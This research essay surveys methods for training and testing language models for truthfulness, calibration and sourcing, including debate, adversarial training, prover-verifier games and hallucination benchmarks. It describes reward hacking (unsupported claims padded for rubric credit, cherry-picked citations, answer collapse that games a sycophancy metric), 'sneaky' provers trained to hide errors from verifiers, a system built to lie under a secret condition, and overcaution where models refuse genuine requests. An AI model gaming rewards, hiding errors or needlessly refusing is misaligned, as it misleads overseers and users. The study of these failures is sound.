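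*Chaining the Evidence*, by contrast, starts from questions with a known answer. A reward for the final answer alone, as in ordinary RLVR, doesn't distinguish a guess from a documented finding. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) therefore builds its rubric from the question itself. Take the question "In which city did the mathematician who proved the well-ordering theorem in 1904 die?" It breaks down into two statements with gaps: somebody proved the theorem in 1904, and that person died in a certain city. The reward then takes three steps:

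1. A check of whether the model's reply names the missing person and city.
2. A check of each completed statement against the pages the reply cites.
3. A check of whether the supported statements connect to one another and lead to the final answer.

The answer "Freiburg" alone would be correct but would fail every step. A reply that cites a good page on Zermelo's proof but no source for his death would pass the second step for only one statement, and that statement would not lead to the answer. The method depends on synthetic questions whose structure the developer knows in advance. A user's question about why mathematicians resisted Zermelo's proof doesn't come with a list of statements to check.

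### What a check of support can miss

Some claims follow from the evidence although no source states them. If one page gives Zermelo's year of birth as 1871 and another gives his year of death as 1953, a report can safely say that he lived past 80. A checker that compares the claim with one page at a time will find no support for it. GopherCite had this limit because it could use only one quotation per answer. If training penalises such sound inferences, the model will learn to copy its sources instead of combining them.

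The opposite mistake is to infer something the sources don't justify. GopherCite dated the events in a poem to "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted as evidence a verse that contained no date. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's false statements mostly came from paraphrasing or combining information badly, and that raters had trouble spotting the subtler ones. Such mistakes are hard to penalise because the cited page is on the right subject and agrees with most of the sentence.

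A lenient judge will pass many unsound inferences, while a strict one will also reject sound ones. The third step in *Chaining the Evidence* helps because it evaluates several statements together, but only where the developer already knows how they should connect.

Weak sources are a separate problem. WebGPT cited unreliable pages in some of its TruthfulQA answers, and one answer included the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true. A list of approved sites would help only partly because, as Menick and colleagues point out, even good sources such as Wikipedia contain errors, and no list would cover every subject.

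User votes can't replace a judgement of reliability either. In Search Arena, answers that cited social media or community sites got slightly more votes, and answers that cited Wikipedia got slightly fewer. Miroyan and colleagues sensibly suggest that Wikipedia did worse because encyclopedia articles are often too broad or out of date for the question. A reader who wants last night's football score is right to prefer a news site. But a reward model trained on these votes could learn to penalize Wikipedia citations in general, even for questions about Zermelo, where an encyclopedia is a better source than a social media post.

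A model can also settle on an answer first and look for a citation afterwards. GopherCite saw the search results before it answered, but it wrote the answer before the quotation. In probabilities, this means

$$P(\text{answer}, \text{quote} \mid x, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid x, c)\; P(\text{quote} \mid \text{answer}, x, c),$$

where $x$ is the question and $c$ the retrieved text. The reward checked whether answer and quotation agreed, and Menick and colleagues made no attempt to ensure that the quotation was the reason for the answer. The raters and the reward model saw only the quotation, so neither could tell whether the next paragraph on the page took it back.

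A citation found after the answer can still be useful because the reader can check it, but the model may select only a source that supports its answer. A model that already favours "Berlin" may pass over ten pages that give Freiburg and cite the one careless biography that gives Berlin. The reader would then not know that most of the evidence supports Freiburg.

Gathering quotations before writing the answer doesn't solve this. WebGPT worked in that order, yet it usually accepted a question's assumptions, which Nakano and colleagues took as an early sign of cherry-picking. To prevent cherry-picking, the reward would have to depend on the evidence the model left out as well. Both teams suggest using a second model to search for evidence against the answer.

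A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. When someone asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that said so. The raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, because it explained nothing. A reward for support alone would have given it full marks. A reward that only penalizes false claims creates the same incentive, which is why Kang and colleagues also rewarded their model for each true fact.

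Rubrics counter empty answers by rewarding coverage, but they can also reward unsupported claims. Suppose a report makes ten claims, all with supporting citations, and $R_{\text{cite}}$ is the share of claims with support. Adding an eleventh claim with no support lowers that share to 91%, which lowers the reward by 0.018 under the weights in *DEEPRUBRIC*. If the new claim satisfies a criterion worth a tenth of the rubric, it adds 0.05. The model therefore earns more by including the claim, even if it has found no evidence for it. A developer can remove this incentive by giving credit for a factual criterion only when a cited page supports the claim, as *Chaining the Evidence* does in its second step.

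## Adversarial training for better habits of reasoning and assertion

Training can correct only the mistakes that come up in training. A model that cites its sources well on ordinary questions may still go wrong when a question contains a false premise. If a user wrongly assumes that Zermelo died in Berlin and asks why he moved back there, the model may invent a reason and attach a link to it. Adversarial training searches for inputs like this, trains the model on the ones it gets wrong, and then repeats the search on the updated model.

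### The proposal

Evans and colleagues call a system robustly truthful if it rarely states a negligent falsehood and withdraws or corrects the few it does state when a user asks further questions. They doubt that ordinary fine-tuning would achieve this. A model trained on scholarly questions about politics might fail in a heated online argument or on a question about neuroscience, and would be more likely to fail if someone tried to trip it up. They suggest training on the situations most likely to produce falsehoods, especially those where the system "thinks it's being truthful but it actually isn't". Other AI systems could generate huge numbers of these situations.

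Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, argues in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022) that building truthful language models is practice for the larger problem of building a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. The two problems are similar because rare failures matter in both, and human approval eventually becomes too weak a guide. He proposes two provisional targets for the claims a text assistant makes without a hedge. In ordinary use, 99.9% of them should not be negligent falsehoods. And 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should be unable to get a negligent falsehood out of it in ten exchanges.

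The first target is less strict than it sounds, because a reply with 20 unhedged claims would still contain a negligent falsehood about 2% of the time if errors were independent. A model could also meet both targets by hedging everything, so Hilton adds that it should not hedge where most people would find hedging unreasonable. He restricts the targets to negligent falsehoods because a determined questioner can always find the limits of a model's knowledge. He expected that WebGPT's methods, with some form of debate and adversarial training, could reach the targets without any fundamental new insight.

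The full procedure is a loop:

1. An adversary, human or machine, looks for a prompt that draws out a false or overconfident answer. It might use a false premise, an obscure subject or a user who insists on a mistake.
2. A judge decides whether the answer is wrong or too confident.
3. The model trains on a corrected answer, or on a reward that penalises the bad one.
4. The adversary searches for failures in the new version.

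Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss over prompts. Adversarial training instead aims for

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x')\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $A(x)$ for the different ways of asking question $x$, and $L$ for the loss on the model's answer. The inner maximum is the worst version of each question. Nobody can search every version, so in practice the model trains on the worst one the adversary finds.

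Adversarial training makes a model more truthful only if the adversary finds the failures that matter in real use, the judge correctly identifies wrong answers, and what the model learns carries over to new prompts.

### Training on hard inputs

Most experiments so far use a fixed set of difficult prompts and omit the repeated search. Consistency training is the simplest version. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They then added a sentence saying the user preferred a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer. They called this bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Their other method, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model so that its internal state when it reads the question with the added sentence resembles its state without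 it.

The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong option that the user suggested on MMLU questions, which were not in the training data. The last two columns give accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion.

| Model | Avoided: before | BCT | ACT | DPO | Accuracy: before | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
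| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

The gains were about 10 to 15 points in the Gemma models and much smaller in Gemini, which already resisted most suggestions. For DPO, Irpan and colleagues paired each model's answer to the plain question with its answer to the altered one and marked the first as better. This worked best in the smallest model and made Gemini worse. Ordinary SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, lowered Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. Training on the model's own answers avoids this loss, but it can't teach the model anything it would get wrong when asked plainly.

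Training on misleading context helped much less in finance. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested models on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, after adding an invented user profile that pointed away from the reference answer. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, got 79% right without the profile and 36% with it. Fine-tuning the model on 1,000 examples from another finance dataset, half of them with similar misleading profiles, raised accuracy only from 36% to 38%. When the profile came from a memory search instead of the prompt, accuracy was 32% before fine-tuning and 31% after.

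The training had a somewhat larger effect on disclosure. Among wrong answers, the share that did not mention the profile's influence fell from 83% to 73% with the profile in the prompt, and from 89% to 79% with the memory search. The run was short and updated only a small set of added weights, and results varied more after training, so this is a weak test of what the method could do.

In a third experiment, which had a better control, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (*Beyond Belief*, 2026) studied assistants that can send messages, make payments and change calendars. They fine-tuned two models to refuse 249 false notices written by language models and to carry out the requests in 249 genuine notices. The control models had the same amount of training but saw only genuine notices. The test used 204 real scams and false claims, adapted to the simulated tools, and 203 genuine requests. In half of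 the conditions, the model first had to rate how credible the notice was.

| Model and prompt | Acted on attacks: untrained | Control | Trained on false notices | Carried out genuine requests: control | Trained on false notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
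| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Training on generated notices also helped against real attacks, which is better evidence of generalisation than a test on more notices from the same generator. The control results also show that training on examples of carrying out requests can make a model more gullible. The training therefore looks more effective when compared with the control than with the original models. Llama's rate was 70 points below the control's but 50 points below the untrained model's. Without the credibility question, Llama's results varied so much across three training runs that the difference from the control might have been zero.

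Both the protection and its downside were largest when the prompt asked about credibility. Gemma refused many more genuine requests after that question but almost none without it. The models may therefore have learned partly to recognise false notices and partly to be wary whenever someone brings up trust.

### Opponents who argue

In these experiments the adversary only supplies the prompt, but in a debate it also argues against the model. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. If one side makes a false claim, the other has a reason to expose it, so the judge may be able to find the truth without checking every claim.

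*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes an early test in which people played every role. Students, many of them from New York University's debate team, argued about stories from QuALITY. The judges had not read the stories and could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. For comparison, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. By the later stages, judges reached about 84% accuracy with debate, some 10 points more than with an adviser, and the debates used 68% as many words.

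In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. A tool marked which quotations appeared in the story, and strict word limits kept either side from winning by writing more.

| Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with debate | With one adviser | With no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 84% | about 74% | – |
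| Language models | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Language models | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that a preference model scored as most likely to convince the judge. In debates, this raised the judge's accuracy, because the added persuasiveness helped models more when they defended the right answer than when they defended the wrong one. With a single adviser and no opponent, it lowered accuracy. This resembles the result of Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF taught a model to win approval for wrong answers about the same kind of story.

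That study did not train its debaters, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 8B model on existing debate transcripts and then had it debate copies of itself. The reward for a speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate, so the training needed no reference answers.

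They fed this reward into a modified form of DPO. Ordinary DPO records only which of two speeches did better. The modified version aims for a preference of

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big),$$

where $r$ is the judge's confidence and $\gamma$ a constant. With $\gamma = 5$, speeches that leave the judge 70% and 60% confident would give a target of 62%, while speeches at 95% and 5% would give 99%. Small differences in persuasiveness therefore have less influence on the debater than large ones.

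Training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training them to persuade without an opponent produced no such gain. But much of debate's advantage came from letting the judge see both sides. When the judge read two one-sided cases, neither written in reply to the other, accuracy rose most of the way to the level of debate, though it did not improve as the advocates became more skilled. Bowman had also reported rising judge accuracy in early training runs with Claude 2, but Arnesen and colleagues write that earlier attempts to train debaters had not produced a significant gain.

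### Solutions that a weaker model can check

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also applies adversarial training to written reasoning, using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. Training rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated. This is closer to the full adversarial loop than any of the experiments on hard inputs, because the opponent adapts in every round.

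Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, whereas rewarding correct answers alone could make solutions harder to check. The sneaky prover improved as well, and people became worse at spotting its mistakes. The method therefore teaches one role to reason in a way that others can check and the other to hide errors. It needs known answers to tell the roles apart, so in a subject without them, the verifier would have no reliable labels to learn from.

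### What an adversary can miss

An adversary usually finds the kinds of failure its designers thought of. GPT-5.2's accuracy on FinanceBench stayed at 87% or above when users objected to its answers or proposed wrong ones, but fell to 49% when the prompt contained a misleading user profile. A search that tried only objections and wrong suggestions from users would have found almost nothing to correct.

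An automated search for adversarial examples can go wrong before the target model is tested. Kanaan and colleagues asked four language models to write misleading stories about subjects such as elections and health. One of the four, GPT-4o-mini, then filtered the 10,794 stories and kept 8,201 that it rated credible and likely to be shared. When two people examined 150 of these, they classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. The filter had selected for plausibility, which favored true stories. None of the stories contained a specific request to the reader, so the researchers had to generate separate notices to test the assistants' actions. The filter rejected all 400 of the new notices about consumer finance, the category closest to common payment scams.

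Rare failures are hard to find by sampling alone. If one prompt in 10,000 produces a certain falsehood, an adversary that picks prompts at random needs to try about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. Evans and colleagues describe a harder case, where a developer deliberately builds a system that lies only under a secret condition. They suggest that tools for examining a model's internal workings could help identify situations to test that its behaviour so far has not revealed.

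### When the judge is wrong

An adversarial search for the model's mistakes also finds the judge's mistakes. Suppose the model answers 5% of prompts wrong, and the judge misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then half of the answers the judge marks as wrong are right. If training reduces the model's error rate to 1% and the judge's stays the same, about 84% of the answers marked as wrong are right. Unless the judge improves along with the model, later rounds mostly train the model against correct answers.

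Debate reduces the judge's errors but leaves many. In the human study, after months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions. Bowman worries that people may have blind spots that training cannot remove. Some true answers may also need an argument too complex for any human judge to follow.

The label can also be open to dispute. One question in the finance experiment is about how many days Amazon took on average to pay its suppliers in 2017. In the invented profile, the user's team calculates this figure with a simplified formula and stores its earlier results that way. The benchmark counts the standard formula as right. But an analyst might well want the figure that matches the team's other reports, and a reply that used the team's formula, with a note to that effect, would serve that user well. A judge that marked this reply wrong would train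 the model to ignore relevant instructions.

### A reward without a judge

One response to unreliable judges is to do without them. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) based their reward on the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Respondents answer a question and also predict how others will answer. Someone who holds an opinion has reason to think it is more common than other people do, so a sincere opinion tends to turn up more often than the group predicts. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

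Here the respondents were 64 replies from the same model to the same true-or-false question, each with a user's opinion attached. If a share $\bar x_k$ of the replies gives answer $k$, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the predictions for that share, a reply that gives answer $k$ and predicts the shares $y$ earns

$$\underbrace{\log \frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}} \;-\; \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar x \,\|\, y)}_{\text{prediction error}}.$$

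The prediction error is zero when a reply's prediction matches the group's answers exactly. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a sycophantic reply scores lower than an honest one in the limit of a large group, under several assumptions about how the model forms its answers.

They trained SmolLM3 3B with this reward and with parts of it. A flip occurs when adding the user's opinion changes the model's answer. They asked the model for an answer and a prediction in the training prompt, and for only an answer in the plain prompt. All figures are percentage-point changes on 100 test questions. Accuracy is for questions with the user's opinion attached.

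| Reward | Training prompt: flips | Accuracy | Plain prompt: flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | −18.5 | +20 | −19.0 | +13 |
| Information score only | −24.0 | −25 | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −20.9 | +20 | −13.6 | +11 |
| Known answers | −21.9 | +22 | −18.0 | +17 |

With both parts, the flip rate under the plain prompt fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. That is close to the result of training on known answers.

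With the information score alone, the flip rate under the training prompt fell furthest, to under 2%, but the model had learned to give the same answer to every question. Its accuracy on the validation questions, which were balanced between true and false, was near 50% with or without the user's opinion. It scored well on the measure of sycophancy because its answer stayed the same whatever the user's opinion was.

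The reward can cause this collapse by favoring the more common answer. Suppose 90% of the replies say "true", while every reply predicts an even split. Each "true" then scores $\log(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$ and each "false" scores $\log(0.1/0.5) \approx -1.61$, whatever the facts are. This advantage would disappear if the predictions matched the actual split, but the information score doesn't reward accurate predictions. Once all the replies agree, they all receive the same reward, so GRPO has no difference to learn from. Another model, Phi-3, collapsed in the same way even with the full reward, and its flip rate on the validation questions fell to zero. The researchers had to check accuracy against known answers to choose an earlier version.

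It is also unclear why the prediction score worked, since it doesn't depend on the reply's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested explanations, one of which is that the prompt told the model it would earn more for surprisingly common answers. In three other model families, the full reward hardly changed the flip rate on these questions. Each setting also had only one training run.

Even a perfect version of this reward would favour what the model believes. If most of the replies sincerely said that Zermelo died in Berlin, training would reinforce that mistake. In Evans and colleagues' terms, the reward is for honesty, and it improves truthfulness only where the model's beliefs are right.

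### Stubbornness and blanket caution

The adversary in most of these experiments plays a user who is wrong. Real users are often right, and a model trained only on mistaken ones may learn to disregard them all. Suppose a model thinks that Zermelo died in either Freiburg or Berlin and gives Freiburg a 60% chance. A user then says Berlin. How confident the model should now be in Freiburg depends on how reliable such users are. If a user is right with probability $a$, independently of the model's own evidence, the odds of Freiburg become

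$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{1-a}{a}.$$

If a model is 60% confident in its answer and a user disagrees, its confidence should stay at 60% if users are right half the time. If users are right 75% of the time, its confidence should drop to 33% and it should change its answer. If users are never right, as in a training set where their objections are deliberate mistakes, its confidence should rise to 100%. A proper scoring rule wouldn't prevent this, because on such a training set the rule rewards the model for treating disagreement as proof that its answer was right.

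The tests would be unlikely to reveal that a model had learned to ignore valid corrections. Irpan and colleagues measured resistance only to wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored every user would score perfectly. They acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. Mytsyk and colleagues' flip rate counts changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so a model that used a hint to correct its own mistake would count as sycophantic. A developer could include users who make valid corrections in both the training and the test, in roughly the proportions that occur in real use, and score the model on whether it ends up with the right answer.

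Caution can also spread to requests that don't call for it. Kanaan and colleagues found that a simple warning in the prompt cut the rate at which Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on false notices from 29% to 7%, but also cut the share of genuine requests it carried out from 89% to 48%. Consistency training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, had a similar effect. It reduced the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 68% to 3%, but the share of harmless, suspiciously worded requests that the model answered fell from 98% to 73%. A model with the equivalent fault in factual answers would hedge every sentence that sounds controversial, regardless of what it knows about the subject.

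### From accurate judges to calibrated answers

The debate experiments measured the judge's conclusions, and their findings on calibration are also about the judge. Khan and colleagues found that human judges' confidence was better calibrated after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Arnesen and colleagues improved the calibration of their judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, by fine-tuning it on human verdicts before they trained any debaters.

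Training gave the debaters no incentive to become calibrated. Each had to defend an assigned answer, and its reward rose with the judge's confidence in that answer, whether or not it was true. In one transcript, two copies of the trained model argue about why a family in a story is travelling. One claims that the text explicitly presents the journey as missionary work, and the other claims that the text explicitly presents it as a way to make money. Calibration training is supposed to remove this kind of overconfidence. It does no harm while an opponent is there to reply, but a user who asks an ordinary question hears only one side. LACIE comes closer to training the habit such a user needs, because its speaker learned to be convincing only when it was right.

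Debate could still help indirectly, by supplying labels for a calibration reward such as RLCR where no answer key exists. The model would answer and state a confidence, a debate would decide whether the answer was right, and the verdict would take the place of the known solution. If the judge is right with probability $a$, an answer with a chance $p$ of being true has a chance

$$v = a\,p + (1-a)(1-p)$$

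of winning the verdict, assuming the judge errs equally often in both directions. A proper scoring rule would train the model to state $v$. The table uses the accuracies that Khan and colleagues measured.

| True chance of being right | One adviser, model judge (54%) | Debate, model judge (76%) | Debate, human judge (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 71% | 80% |
| 60% | 51% | 55% | 58% |
| 30% | 48% | 40% | 35% |

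If verdicts were based on a single adviser, the model would learn to state about 50% confidence in every answer. If they were based on debate, it would state more confidence in strong answers than in weak ones, but the gap would be too small. A developer who knew the judge's accuracy could correct this by solving the formula for $p$. However, judges err more on some questions than on others, and nobody can measure their accuracy on questions with no known answer, so the correction would have to rely on accuracy measured on questions that people can check.

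## Testing whether the trained model is calibrated and well sourced

After training, a developer needs tests that don't share the weaknesses of the training reward. OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had the same weaknesses as the reward. A sounder series of tests starts with questions that have fixed answers, then adds questions whose answers change over time, users who object to the model's answers, citations that a person has to open and check, and a subject that fine-tuning left out.

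### Questions the model can and can't answer

The first test mixes questions the model should be able to answer with questions it can't. The developer can sort them by sampling the base model, and can add questions that nobody can answer, such as what Zermelo's favourite café in Zürich was called. The test needs both kinds because answerable questions alone wouldn't show whether the model guesses when it doesn't know, and a model that always abstains would get full marks if every question were unanswerable.

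The type of mistake suggests what went wrong in training. If the trained model gets facts wrong that the base model reliably answered correctly, fine-tuning has probably interfered with them. If it guesses at facts the base model never learned, the likely causes are example answers that asserted unfamiliar facts and rewards that gave no credit for abstaining. If it says "I don't know" to questions it could answer before, the developer may have reused abstention labels from a weaker model.

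Suppose Model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right. Model B answers 70 of them, gets 55 right, and abstains on the other 30.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 15 |
| No answer | 0 | 30 |
| Score if each error costs a point | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 33% |

A has the higher accuracy, but B scores higher when the penalty for each error is one point. They tie when the penalty is a fifth of a point. In the threshold scoring of Kalai and colleagues, that penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 17%, so A is the better model only for people who want an answer even when its chance of being right is that low. If both models gave the same answers to the 70 questions B attempted, A got 5 of the other 30 right, which is also about 17%.

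The last row shows what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, but not how often users will see an error. A model with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones would score 100%, the same as A, even though it makes an eighth as many errors. None of the rows accounts for stated confidence, so the developer should also ask the model for its confidence in each answer and compute ECE and the Brier score.

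### How released models score

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a large public test of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, the company launched a revised version, described in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, without tools.

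The test reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The Net Score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the measure in the last row of the example, with partly correct answers counted alongside abstentions:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

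These were the leaders at launch. Some models appear at more than one effort setting.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Score | Gemini 4 Carbon: 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max): 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max): 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max): 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh): 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh): 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon: 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% | Command A+: 14% |

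Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon differ much as Models A and B do. Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and Net Score of 46 mean that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%, since it answered wrongly on 22 of every 32 questions it didn't get right. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to the rest. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Carbon if a wrong answer lost less than about half a point.

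Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but was not in the top three on Net Score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 may be due to chance, because each Net Score has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points with 3,000 questions.

When the first version came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Anthropic led because of its low hallucination rate, while OpenAI and xAI did well because of their accuracy. Artificial Analysis later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on that version, at 57%. Anthropic now leads on accuracy and Google on hallucination rate, and no OpenAI model is among the leaders on any of the three measures. The revision dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models now score lower,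 so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

Kalai and colleagues wanted penalties for errors in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, and this test is now part of one. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For a model with accuracy $a$ and hallucination rate $h$, a guess with a chance $p$ of being right then raises the index only if

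$$p > \frac{1}{3 - 2a - h}.$$

For Model B the threshold is 64%, so the index would reward it for withholding weak guesses. For Model A the formula gives 125%, so it would gain by withholding even an answer that was certain to be right. This happens because the denominator of the hallucination rate includes abstentions but not right answers. Another part of the index, HLE-Diamond, has a weight of 10% and still gives credit only for right answers, so guessing carries no penalty there.

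### Whether the wording reveals a guess

In a chat, the user can tell a guess from a well-founded answer only if the wording differs. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested this with five open-weight models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia. They asked 142 factual questions both in full and without the detail that identified the subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?", to which the best reply is to ask which chief.

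The models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and only 6% of those answers mentioned the missing detail or the assumption they relied on. Their answers were wrong 39% of the time for complete questions and 52% of the time for incomplete ones.

Across both forms, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. The figure ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was a real but weak warning. If hedging is the only signal and an answer either has a hedge or doesn't, AUROC is

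$$0.5 + \frac{0.247 - 0.111}{2} \approx 0.57.$$

Sadi and colleagues used three levels of certainty and got 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged ones were still wrong 40% of the time.

The headline figure probably overstates how often users got no warning. The researchers counted answers with "likely" or "generally" as unhedged, just like plain statements. Their prompt also asked the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, which raised the error rate. But the models hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27% against 22%, a difference that could be due to chance), even though the incomplete questions were clearly missing a detail.

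The study also shows how easily a test can penalise the right behaviour. The two raters agreed on correctness 92.5% of the time, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong, so the researchers had to relabel 247 replies. If a developer had used the original labels as a training reward, the model would have learned to guess which chief the user meant instead of asking.

Adding more hedges to wrong answers may not be enough, because readers have to notice the hedges. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes research by the Open Data Institute, which found that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems partly because they overlook signs of error. Developers should therefore also test the hedged answers on readers.

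### Questions whose answers have changed

Some facts, such as who is prime minister, change over time, unlike Zermelo's place of death. The second test asks about facts that changed after the model's pretraining data ended, and repeats the questions over time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Staff scored the replies on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which covers balance on public issues.

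The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented old information as current. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken office in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 for an asylum support rate that had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct answer on some days, which was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but said 2022 on others. Full Fact's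 chief executive, Chris Morris, said the answers had the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet.

One error came from a calculation. When asked how many people had crossed the Channel in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The result, 12,210, wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August. The answer would have been wrong even with an accurate citation for each of the two original figures.

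A stale answer can mean that the model didn't search, that the search returned an old page, or that the model answered from memory despite finding a current page. The developer can distinguish the last cause from the first two by putting a current page in the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, the problem was a missing search or an old page. If it still names Starmer, training has probably taught it to rely too much on memory.

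The test should also include questions that no web page has settled yet, because a chatbot with search may only have to repeat a fact-check that is already online. Full Fact has recorded chatbots' mistakes before publishing its own articles on the same claims. It has also written about Grok saying that a video of a fire in Glasgow was from Tel Aviv. Repeating 22 questions daily helps measure consistency, but it doesn't make them representative of everything people ask.

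### Objections with and without a good reason

The third test mixes three kinds of objection: a bare "Are you sure?", a wrong answer with an invented source, and a correct answer with a real source. Suppose three models each get 60 of 100 questions right at first. The user then makes a false objection to every right answer and a valid correction to every wrong answer.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
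|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |
| Always accepts the objection | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 40 |
| Usually changes only for a good reason | 54 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 86 |

With false objections alone, the model that never changes its answer would get 100% and the third model 90%.

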